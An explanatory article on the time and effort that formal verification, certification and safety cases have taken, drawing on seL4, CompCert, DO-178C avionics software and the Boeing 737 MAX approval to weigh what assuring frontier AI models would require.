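# How long safety certification and formal verification have taken, and what that implies for frontier AI

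## Proofs, certificates and safety cases, and how to time them

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe or correct, whether by proof, testing, argument or review. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all depend on it, and for some products it has taken years. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, release new ones months or sometimes weeks apart. If these models need assurance as strong as a reactor or an aircraft gets, either the assurance has to become faster or the releases have to wait for it. How much faster it could become depends on what took up those years, which is harder to tell from the records than it looks.

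### Three kinds of assurance

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, with a computer checking every step. The specification is the exact statement of what the system must do or must never do. Even a one-line program shows how this differs from testing. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, their report on the proof of a small operating-system kernel of that name, give this fragment of the language C, in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

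`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line of the program and take both branches. Testers call that full coverage, and both tests pass. The program still fails with a division by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and when x = 0 and y = −1.

Anyone trying to prove the program safe will find those inputs. In the first branch, the proof has to show that y is not zero, but the only fact available there is that x is less than y, which doesn't rule out zero. The proof can't be completed until the programmer adds a check, or a condition such as "both numbers are positive". The attempt would also reveal a third failure, which Klein and colleagues don't count. Dividing the most negative number a C integer can hold by −1 gives a result one too large to store.

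If both inputs are positive, the proof succeeds and the program never fails at a division. The program may still be useless, because C discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers. Someone who wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger would get 0 for all positive inputs unless x and y were equal. Klein's *Operating System Verification*, a survey from around 2008, explains that verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the program people need. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) warns that this also applies to proofs written by AI, since the checker rejects bad proofs but cannot detect a mistake in the specification.

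Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, software like Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and a small trusted core of that software checks them, so it doesn't matter who wrote a proof or how. People still have to judge the specification and the assumptions. The seL4 proof establishes functional correctness, the property that a program always behaves as specified, assuming that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code all work.

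Certification is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a standard. The developer assembles the documents and test results, and the authority decides. For an airliner in the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration. Klein describes software certification as mostly a judgement of process, meaning how the team developed the software, who worked on it, and which tests and inspections they ran. The authority looks at the people and their discipline because the worth of a test depends heavily on the skill of the person who chose it. Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, has seven levels. At the time of Klein's survey, even the highest level required formal treatment only down to the high-level design, and an informal argument could connect that design to the running code.

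A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and ties it to a given application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (such as keeping a risk below some threshold), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Its author has to explain why the evidence is enough, so a checklist of good practices is not sufficient.

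The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Sometimes the regulator both examines the case and decides. In British nuclear power, the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the case, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR inspectors have their own guide for judging it, *Safety cases*. Critics argue that a good case is so hard to write and review that a bad one can give false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

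### Four ways to measure the time

A hypothetical company makes the controller for a railway level crossing. Two engineers spend three months writing down what the barrier must never do. Five engineers then spend a year on proofs and tests. The company submits its file, and the authority approves it eight months later. For two of those eight months, the file is back with the company, where three engineers correct faults the reviewers found. A year after approval, the company changes a sensor. Two engineers spend three months redoing the affected proofs and tests, and the authority takes one more month to approve the result.

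| Measure | What it counts | The crossing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Everyone's work added up, in person-years (one person working for one year) | 6 person-years |
| Calendar time | Start to finish, whatever the number of people | 23 months |
| Review time | Submission to decision | 8 months |
| Re-assurance time | Repeating the work after a change | 4 months |

A newspaper could truthfully report that assuring the controller took six years, two years or eight months. Even the review time is disputable, because the authority could fairly say it held the file for only six months.

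Published records mix these measures. *ProofPeer* (Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues, 2014) lists large proof projects with their dates and headcounts. One person worked on the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem from 2000 to 2005, and 17 people worked on seL4 from 2004 to 2009, so both projects took about five years. Multiplying people by years would overstate the effort on seL4. It gives 85 person-years, while Klein and colleagues put the proof at about 20, plus two and a half for designing and writing the kernel. Presumably most of the 17 were involved for only part of the project or had other work.

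### Five stages

Every assurance effort goes through five stages: stating the requirement, producing evidence, getting outside review, repairing any faults found, and assuring the system again after a change.

Stating the requirement takes fairly little effort when somebody knows how the system should behave. Tuch, Klein and Heiser's *OS Verification -- Now!* describes a pilot study from before the seL4 project, in which a final-year undergraduate formally specified much of the interface of L4, an existing kernel. L4's manual was unusually detailed, but it still proved incomplete and ambiguous in many places and inconsistent in a few, so the intended behaviour occasionally had to come from the designers or the source code.

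Producing evidence means writing proofs, running tests or assembling the argument of a safety case. Donaldson, who has spent much of a career on these methods, writes that one never knows how close a proof is to being finished, because a minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which then has to be carried through every theorem that depends on it. Teams fix bugs throughout this stage as well as after the review, because they often discover them when a proof step fails.

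Outside reviewers set their own schedule. They don't need to check the mechanical part of a proof, only its specification and assumptions, but they have to read nearly everything for a certificate or a safety case.

For a fast-changing product, the hardest part of assurance is repeating it after changes. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, whom Donaldson quotes, saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program is any easier than verifying the original. Donaldson also cites reports from engineers at Amazon Web Services, who found that verified code stopped verifying after minor and seemingly unrelated changes. On one system the problem grew until it delayed deployments. Safety cases can expire too. In the sketch that Buhl and colleagues give for a frontier model, the developer must prepare a new case once further training has used more than a tenth of the original pre-training compute,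 or once better prompting and surrounding software have improved the model by more than the gains expected in a year.

The stages matter because a tool may speed up one without speeding up the others. If AI agents had done the crossing company's proofs and tests in one month instead of 12, calendar time would have fallen from 23 months to 12, and eight of those 12 would have been review.

### Predicting a project from earlier ones

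The standard method for predicting new schedules from old ones is reference-class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006) sets it out in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg calls this the outside view. Forecasters more naturally take the inside view, in which they work through the plan step by step, and their predictions are usually too optimistic.

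In the standard example, Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then tried to recall how similar teams had fared from the same point. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

With enough data, the method gives usable numbers. From 172 completed road projects, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated that planners should add 15 per cent to the budget if they accept an even chance of overspending, and 32 per cent if they accept a one-in-five chance. For IT systems, the same guidance gives only a range of 10 to 200 per cent, with no underlying distribution.

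High-assurance software is closer to the IT case. There are few projects, and they differ a lot. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) explains that a class limited to close matches becomes too small to support a forecast, while a broader one includes cases that don't resemble the one in question. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and frontier models are among these. Project size also complicates forecasting. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of large machine-checked proofs, reports studies of seL4 in which effort rose in proportion to the length of the proof, and the length of the proof rose with the square of the size of the statement proved. If both relations hold elsewhere, a statement twice as long takes about four times the work, so scaling up linearly from a small project greatly underestimates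 the effort.

The seL4 team forecast its effort rather well. In 2005, after a pilot that took about 1.5 person-years and covered roughly 5 per cent of L4's code, Tuch and colleagues estimated that the full verification would take about 20 person-years, including tools. Scaling up the pilot in proportion would have given 30, and the actual figure was about 20. The match slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the team ended up designing a new kernel with the proof in mind. People also remember the effort forecast because the project succeeded. The team's forecast of the completion date was less accurate. Klein expected the proofs to be complete in 2008, but Obua and colleagues give 2009 as the end.

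Failed projects leave much thinner records, so Klein's survey is valuable for including them. It covers seven attempts since the 1970s to prove an operating system or its kernel correct, and estimates how much of the proof work each had done. Only KIT, a demonstration kernel with 620 lines of assembler source, had complete proofs. UCLA Secure Unix had finished about 20 per cent of its code proofs after four to five person-years of total effort. PSOS, VFiasco and Coyotos had finished none, although all three produced useful designs or methods. Verisoft and the seL4 proof, still under way at the time of the survey, were 75 and 70 per cent complete.

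An average over finished projects would leave out most of these, making kernel proofs look faster and more likely to succeed than they were. This is survivorship bias. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes the textbook parallel, a study of human lifespans that excludes everyone still alive. UCLA Secure Unix should be recorded as "unfinished after four to five person-years", and statisticians have methods that can use such entries.

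Tool-building distorts the figures in the opposite direction. Of the roughly 20 person-years spent on the seL4 proof, about nine went into proof tools, libraries and other groundwork that later projects could reuse. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Reactive Systems* (2023) reports an effort of about 24 person-months, eight of which went into the reusable framework. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to need only six person-years. That may well be right, but it is an inside view from people who had just finished their first proof and had not yet attempted a second.

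Development and assurance also overlap, so nobody can say exactly when assurance began. While part of the seL4 team designed a first, limited kernel, another part built proof libraries. The verifiers then wrote the abstract specification and began proving properties of the design while the developers were still finishing the C code, and the proofs led to changes in the design. Timing such a project from its first day counts some development as assurance, while timing it from the day the code was finished misses much of the proof work and assumes that the product didn't change during verification.

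## The seL4 microkernel and the CompCert compiler

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel does only the few jobs that need this control, such as switching between programs and passing messages among them. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them from interfering with one another. When the seL4 team finished its proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines. The drawback of such a small kernel is that nearly every part depends on the others, so some changes to seL4 took a great deal of work to prove.

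### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. Klein and colleagues illustrate them with the scheduler, the code that chooses which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread. The C code implements that search with pointers and arrays, and is fast enough for real use. The team wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, used a tool to translate it into Isabelle as the executable specification, and then wrote the C by hand.

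One description refines another if it never does anything the other rules out. The Haskell scheduler refines the abstract one because the highest-priority runnable thread is, after all, a runnable thread. Proving this for a whole kernel takes a relation R between low-level states and high-level ones, under which, say, a linked list in memory stands for a set of threads. For each kernel operation, the team had to prove the following:

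*If R(s, σ) holds and the low-level operation can lead from s to s′, then the high-level operation can lead from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.*

If this is true of every operation, no sequence of operations can take the kernel outside its specification. The team proved it between the abstract and executable specifications, and again between the executable specification and the C code. Together the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification. The team's model lets programs running on the kernel do anything to their own memory, so the result covers malicious programs too.

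The result also depends on things the team did not prove. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists 7,500 lines of verified C. The other 1,200 lines are start-up code, which the team assumed was correct. On some processors, the result no longer depends on the compiler being correct, because separate tools now check the machine code against the C. Other gaps remain, including information that leaks through the timing of operations.

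seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. The foundation looks after the kernel and has an interest in saying so, but the code has been open to anyone since 2014. People still find faults outside the proof. In July 2026, seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit Arm processors, the family the original proof covered. The kernel could attempt a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. Klein and colleagues had assumed that such operations were harmless if the kernel used them correctly. The next release followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and in *seL4 News* the foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

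### Where the 20 person-years went

The seL4 project began in 2004 and ended on 29 July 2009, when the team removed the last "sorry" from its proof. In Isabelle, "sorry" marks a theorem that someone has assumed but not yet proved. The team stated hundreds of theorems this way so that several people could work on them at once. The number of sorries was one measure of progress, but an imperfect one, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*. It could rise while the work was going well, because people kept discovering new properties they had to prove. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proof took four years, which presumably excludes the pilot study.

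The team spent nine person-years on reusable tools and libraries, eight on the first refinement proof (from the abstract specification to the executable one), and just under three on the second. It wrote about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, more than 20 for every line of C.

About 80 per cent of the effort on the first refinement went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation. One is that no two objects in memory overlap. Invariants therefore took more than six of the 11 person-years specific to seL4, more than the team spent matching the descriptions to one another.

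The proof also uncovered many errors. The first refinement led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these corrected design mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the second refinement began in earnest, and the proof then found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

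Some of the 20 person-years therefore went into debugging that an ordinary project would have done later, perhaps after release. The total somewhat overstates the effort the proof itself took.

### The cost of changing a proved kernel

The team could not put a general price on re-assurance, but it recorded what several changes cost.

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
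| Small local optimisation | about 1 day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that batches existing calls | 1 day to design and write | under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5 per cent of the code | about 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities took the most effort for their size. A capability in seL4 is a token that identifies an object and gives its holder certain rights over it. Before reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in carefully constrained operations, and the proof relied on those constraints. The developers added reply capabilities to speed up a common exchange, in which one program sends another a request and waits for the reply. The kernel creates a single-use capability in the receiving program and deletes it as soon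 as that program has replied.

Creating or deleting a capability is safe only under a long list of conditions, which the team now had to prove at many new points in the code. Some conditions were false at those points, so the team had to either write special-case proofs or alter the invariants and prove each altered one again for the whole kernel.

Klein and colleagues put this work at 17 per cent of the original proof effort. One person-year is 17 per cent of about six person-years, so they must have been comparing it with the work done up to that point. It is 9 per cent of the final 11 person-years.

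The proofs take so much work because they share invariants. The team can rely on an invariant in one place only if no code elsewhere breaks it. In a kernel with 500 functions, each new invariant therefore requires 500 small proofs, most of them trivial, but any of which may fail. Each new function must also preserve the 150 or so existing invariants. The system call that only combines existing calls took just a week because it adds no invariants and breaks none. If the evidence for an AI model's safety depends on shared assumptions in a similar way, the size of an update will be a poor predictor of how much of that evidence still holds.

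The recorded effort probably makes the method look easier than it is, because the team chose which changes to make. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that maintaining the proofs was significant but sustainable work, and that the team tried to pick changes compatible with the way the kernel works. Features that needed more preparation before verification went onto an experimental branch, and some had been there for a while. He called predicting the work needed for re-proof "a bit of a black art". A company that ships whatever its customers want has less freedom to choose its changes.

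### Predicting the effort

The team tried to study proof effort scientifically. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* brings together the studies behind the two rough rules mentioned earlier, that effort grows linearly with the length of a proof and that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement.

For the first rule, the researchers compared size and effort across six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications. A straight line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in effort. Across 24 individual contributions, a straight line accounted for 93 per cent, but its slope was significantly different, so anyone using the rule on a new project would have to know which slope applies.

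For the second rule, they measured the size of a statement by the number of distinct definitions in it and the size of a proof by its number of lines. A quadratic curve fitted well within each of six projects, four of them parts of seL4, but its steepness varied widely between them. The fit also depended on leaving out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof exists, although the researchers argue that an experienced engineer could guess. When other researchers looked at about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, only about 50 fitted the curve well, and software proofs were prominent among those.

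Both rules cover only the first proof, not the work of verifying software again after it changes. They also require a formal specification. The researchers tried function points, a standard way of sizing software from its requirements, but found that they correlated poorly with code size. A manager who has only informal requirements therefore can't use either rule yet.

The quadratic rule suggests that splitting a system into parts could save effort. Gernot Heiser, one of the project's founders, works out the saving in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026). If effort grows as n² for a specification of size n, splitting the system into k equal, independent parts reduces the effort to k(n/k)², or n²/k, so ten parts would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts would almost certainly add up to more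 than the original. A microkernel is also hard to split because its functions depend so heavily on one another.

### Seventeen more years of proofs

After the team had proved functional correctness, the security proofs took much less effort, because the team could reason about the short abstract specification and carry the result down to the code. Integrity, the property that no program can change data without permission, took about seven person-months, and the main effort ended in early 2011. Confidentiality, the property that no program can learn information without permission, took about 41 person-months and lasted until November 2012. Nearly half of that work was preparation. The abstract specification had left some choices open, and open choices can hide leaks, so the team had to close them all and update the existing proofs. Checking the compiled machine code took roughly two more person-years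 over 20 months.

All this was for 32-bit Arm processors, and each new processor architecture needs its own version of the proofs. Intel's 64-bit architecture and the open RISC-V architecture came next. By May 2021, the team had connected the RISC-V proof to the machine code (Heiser, *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, 2021), and a proof of integrity for RISC-V followed (seL4 Foundation, *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V*). For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft (2026), a company that the leaders of the seL4 proofs founded in 2021, dates the proof of functional correctness to April 2024, integrity to April 2025 and confidentiality to August 2026.

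The original team needed 40 months to get from the functional correctness proof to the confidentiality proof. On 64-bit Arm, the same step took 28 months, even though the methods already existed. These are calendar times, which depend on how many people Proofcraft could assign, so the saving in effort may have been much larger.

The largest new feature in seL4 since 2009 is support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which a vital task such as a control loop shares a processor with less important ones. The kernel has to hold each task to a strict budget of processor time. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) listed this kind of scheduling among the kernel's recent additions. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof in June 2026, about nine years after the code, and so far only for RISC-V.

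*seL4 verification* (McInerney, 2024) reports that MCS made the code only about 15 per cent longer. One of its examples shows how a local change spreads. A task receives its budget as a queue of refills, and the first refill must be at least twice the kernel's own worst-case running time. If it is smaller, the kernel merges it with the refills that follow until it is large enough. This loop is certain to end only if the task's whole budget is at least that minimum. The team therefore needed a new system-wide invariant to guarantee that every task's budget is large enough.

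A lack of money also delayed the work. In comments under his 2021 announcement, Heiser wrote that MCS verification was under way but not fully funded. A member company's donation later paid for the framework of theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation asked for more donations. Cheaper proofs would have reduced the time spent waiting for funding as well as the time spent on the proofs. In March 2026, Heiser still expected the MCS verification to finish in 2027. The RISC-V proof is already finished, but the 64-bit Arm proof is not.

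Verifying multicore support has taken longest. The 2009 proof covers a kernel running on one processor core. Klein and colleagues named a multicore version as future work soon afterwards, but there is still no finished proof of one. The research group's own project is on hold for lack of funds, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification*.

Methods exist for proving small, self-contained concurrent algorithms correct, but Lewis (2024) points out that seL4 is "neither small nor high-level nor modular". Any new method also has to work with more than a million lines of existing proof. Proofcraft is now extending the seL4 proofs to a simpler design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. In 2026, another team used AI agents to verify xv6, a small multicore teaching kernel.

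The seL4 team calculated upper limits on the kernel's response time using Arm's published timings for each processor instruction. When Arm stopped publishing these timings, the analysis became outdated without any change to the kernel, and the researchers had to redo it for RISC-V.

### CompCert

CompCert gives some idea of whether seL4's figures are typical. It is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the source program's behaviour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates CompCert to 2005 and puts its development at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

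That is about a seventh of the effort on seL4, but the pace was similar. CompCert's developers produced about 14,000 lines per person-year, while the seL4 team produced 10,000 with tool-building included, or 15,000 for the two refinement proofs alone. Lines of Rocq and Isabelle are not directly comparable, and two projects are a small sample. But the figures fit the rule that effort grows with the length of the proof, and they suggest that seL4 took so much effort mainly because its proof was so long. Compilers also suit Heiser's division into parts, because they translate a program in a series of passes that a team can prove one at a time.

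Both proofs were complete long before the software was in wide use. In 2017, 12 years after the proof, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* called CompCert a commercial product. Its first use in a product that needed a regulator's approval is harder to date. seL4 flew on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Heiser reports that it first went into a commercial car, NIO's ONVO L60, in 2024. That was 15 years after the proof was finished, and the proof itself had taken five years. Heiser blames the wait largely on a shortage of expertise. seL4 provides no file system, networking or drivers, and few engineers know how to build a good system on top of it.

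### The Common Criteria route

Traditional security evaluation is another way to establish trust in a kernel. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B kernel received a Common Criteria certificate at evaluation assurance level (EAL) 6+ in 2008, the year before the seL4 team finished. The plus sign marks requirements beyond the standard set. According to *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019), an evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest level, treats the requirements formally, the specification and design semi-formally, and the implementation informally.

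INTEGRITY-178B's evaluation included a formal proof that a detailed, handwritten model of the kernel keeps separate programs' data apart, which is a narrower property than functional correctness. Only a careful informal argument linked the model to the code, so a programming mistake could make the real kernel break a property that the model has, and someone who changes the code may forget to update the model. The seL4 proof covers the code itself.

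It is hard to establish whether seL4 also took less time than the INTEGRITY-178B evaluation. The seL4 team's comparisons give neither a duration nor a cost for that evaluation. They rely on an industry rule of thumb that certification at EAL6 costs $1,000 per line of code, which would come to $8.7 million for seL4. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts seL4's actual cost, including design and programming, at under $400 per line. The team's calculation implies about $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, $8.7 million would pay for 63 person-years, nearly three times what seL4 took.

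The rule of thumb is weak evidence, though. *Proof Statistics* gives no source for it. The team first published the rule in 2009 as $10,000 per line and used that figure to calculate a total of $87 million for seL4. Five years later it called the $10,000 a typing error. A rule that could be published with a tenfold error, even in the total, was probably never checked against many real evaluations. It is also unclear whether the $1,000 covers writing the software, as seL4's figure does. And a price per line doesn't measure calendar time or how long the reviewers took.

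The comparison with ordinary software is better supported. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* estimates that seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. The 2016 article puts the factor at only two to three, comparing seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel from a similar university setting. The two estimates seem to differ mostly because the article leaves out the tools. Pistachio took about six person-years, while seL4 took about 13 without its tools and nearly 23 with them.

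A completed proof does not exempt a product from certification. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, describes a current case in the Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from December 2027, and standards bodies are writing a detailed standard for operating systems under it. The draft originally did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that searches the source code for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. Andronick proposed three additions that recognise formal proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three, but the standard is not yet final.

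## Avionics software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike seL4 and CompCert, which anyone can use without permission, an airliner may not carry passengers until an authority has approved its design, including its software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies flight software only as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment it runs in. The public dates therefore cover the whole product, and manufacturers seldom publish how long the software took. The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful exception. From March 2019 to November 2020, airlines could not fly hundreds of finished aircraft, largely because of software.

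### How DO-178C works

RTCA, a US standards body, publishes the main standard for flight software, DO-178C. The first edition dates from 1982. Engineers can design a program as they like, but they must provide evidence that they have met each of the standard's objectives.

The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers judge this first, in a safety assessment that concerns the whole aircraft and its crew more than the code, and all the later work depends on their judgement. If a failure could be catastrophic, the software is at Level A and has 71 objectives. Level B (hazardous) has 69, Level C (major) has 62, Level D (minor) has far fewer, and Level E (no effect on safety) has none.

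The developer then writes a plan for the authority to accept. Engineers turn the aircraft's requirements into increasingly detailed software requirements, and finally into code, recording what each requirement and piece of code is derived from. This is called traceability. A reviewer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Engineers have to explain or remove any code that has no requirement.

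Tests are based on the requirements, and include abnormal inputs. After running them, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing, if the aircraft is on the ground and at least one of its two engines is idling:

`if (on_ground && (left_idle || right_idle)) raise_spoilers();`

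| Test | On the ground | Left engine idling | Right engine idling | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Level C requires tests that run every statement, which test 1 does. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the left engine, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, or 11 for ten conditions. Trying every combination would take 2ⁿ tests, or 1,024 for ten conditions.

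Even Level A coverage would not have caught the division by zero in the C fragment discussed earlier. That program has only one condition, so the two tests that passed already satisfy the rule. Coverage mainly checks the tests. If they never reach some piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

At the higher levels, many objectives require someone other than the author to do the checking. The authority, or specialists acting for it, usually reviews the project at four points: after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. Much of this review takes place while the developer is still working, so review time is hard to isolate.

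### Effort and schedule

One of the fullest public records is of a Brazilian company that developed Level A flight-control software. The work took 54 months from conception to certification (June 2013 to December 2017) and 270,560 hours, or about 148 person-years, for roughly 170,000 lines of code. The team grew from seven people during planning to 45 during coding, and peaked at 55 during verification.

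The company had forecast the effort with COCOMO II, a standard formula:

*person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.11 × 1.77*

The last two numbers come from the engineers' ratings of the project, such as how reliable the software had to be and how experienced the team was. For an expected 140,000 lines, the formula gave 1,257 person-months and a schedule of 30.6 months. The project took 1,780 person-months. More than half of the difference came from underestimating the size, because the formula gives about 1,560 person-months for 170,000 lines. The larger size would have added only about two months to the schedule, but the project finished almost two years late. The seL4 team also forecast its effort better than its completion date.

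The Brazilian team produced about 1,150 lines per person-year, counting design, coding and assurance together. By the same count, the seL4 team produced about 380 lines if work on its tools is included and 670 if it is not. Testing to Level A may therefore take less work per line than a full proof. The comparison somewhat overstates the Brazilian team's productivity, since tools generated some of its code and the hours may leave out a US supplier that wrote the low-level software.

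People often claim that certifying software takes many times as long as writing it. Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year*, an undated item about DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, reports that Level A code that takes one person-year to write could need 6 to 10 person-years to certify. The estimate seems to come from a company's chief executive, and it depends on how much experience the engineers have with the standard.

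On the Brazilian figures, if certification took 6 to 10 times as much effort as coding, coding would have taken roughly 13 to 21 of the 148 person-years, or four to six months for 45 people. That seems short for a project that lasted 54 months, though it is possible, particularly with generated code. For seL4, the proof took a little over four times as much effort as designing and writing the kernel, or eight times with the tools included. A ratio of 6 to 10 is therefore believable for some projects, but weak evidence for a typical one.

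Real-Time Innovations, a vendor, puts avionics software and its DO-178C certification evidence at around $100 per line in some cases. That is at least compatible with the Brazilian project's 1.6 hours per line, since $100 would pay for that work at about $63 an hour. The seL4 team put its own cost at under $400 per line.

These figures don't measure the cost of a change. Rebecca Morrison, a programme director at RTCA, told Avionics that retesting all the software is one of the biggest costs. She recommends keeping parts of the software separate, and showing that they are separate, so that changing a configuration file doesn't require retesting everything. The seL4 team had the same problem with its shared invariants.

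### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification as evidence for some of DO-178C's objectives. For example, a team can prove that a function meets its specification instead of running unit tests on it. The team still has to test the software on the real hardware and justify its trust in the proof tool.

Before the supplement existed, Airbus had already replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for part of the A380's flight software. It also used automatic analysis to work out how much memory programs could need and how long they could run. Its engineers have described replacing tests with proofs as worthwhile. It is unclear how much sooner any aircraft was approved as a result, and the effect may well have been small. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, 43 concern verification, but only 14 of those are about tests and their coverage,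 while the other 29 are about checking requirements, design and code. Formal analysis can help with some of these too, although people still have to decide whether the requirements are right.

### The first approval of the 737 MAX

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to a timeline from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA granted approval a little over five years later, on 8 March 2017. It amended the 737's 1967 certificate, so Boeing needed new evidence mainly for what had changed.

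The new engines were larger than the old ones and sat higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

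MCAS behaved as its designers had specified, so it would have passed tests derived from their requirements. They had it act on a single sensor and act again each time the pilot released the trim switch, and they assumed that pilots would cope if it went wrong. Boeing also misjudged how much harm a failure could do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that Boeing failed to class MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

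The FAA's review might have caught these mistakes, but the agency had handed much of it to Boeing. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), selected employees of a manufacturer make findings on the FAA's behalf. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 per cent of the certification work on the MAX, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process.

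In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

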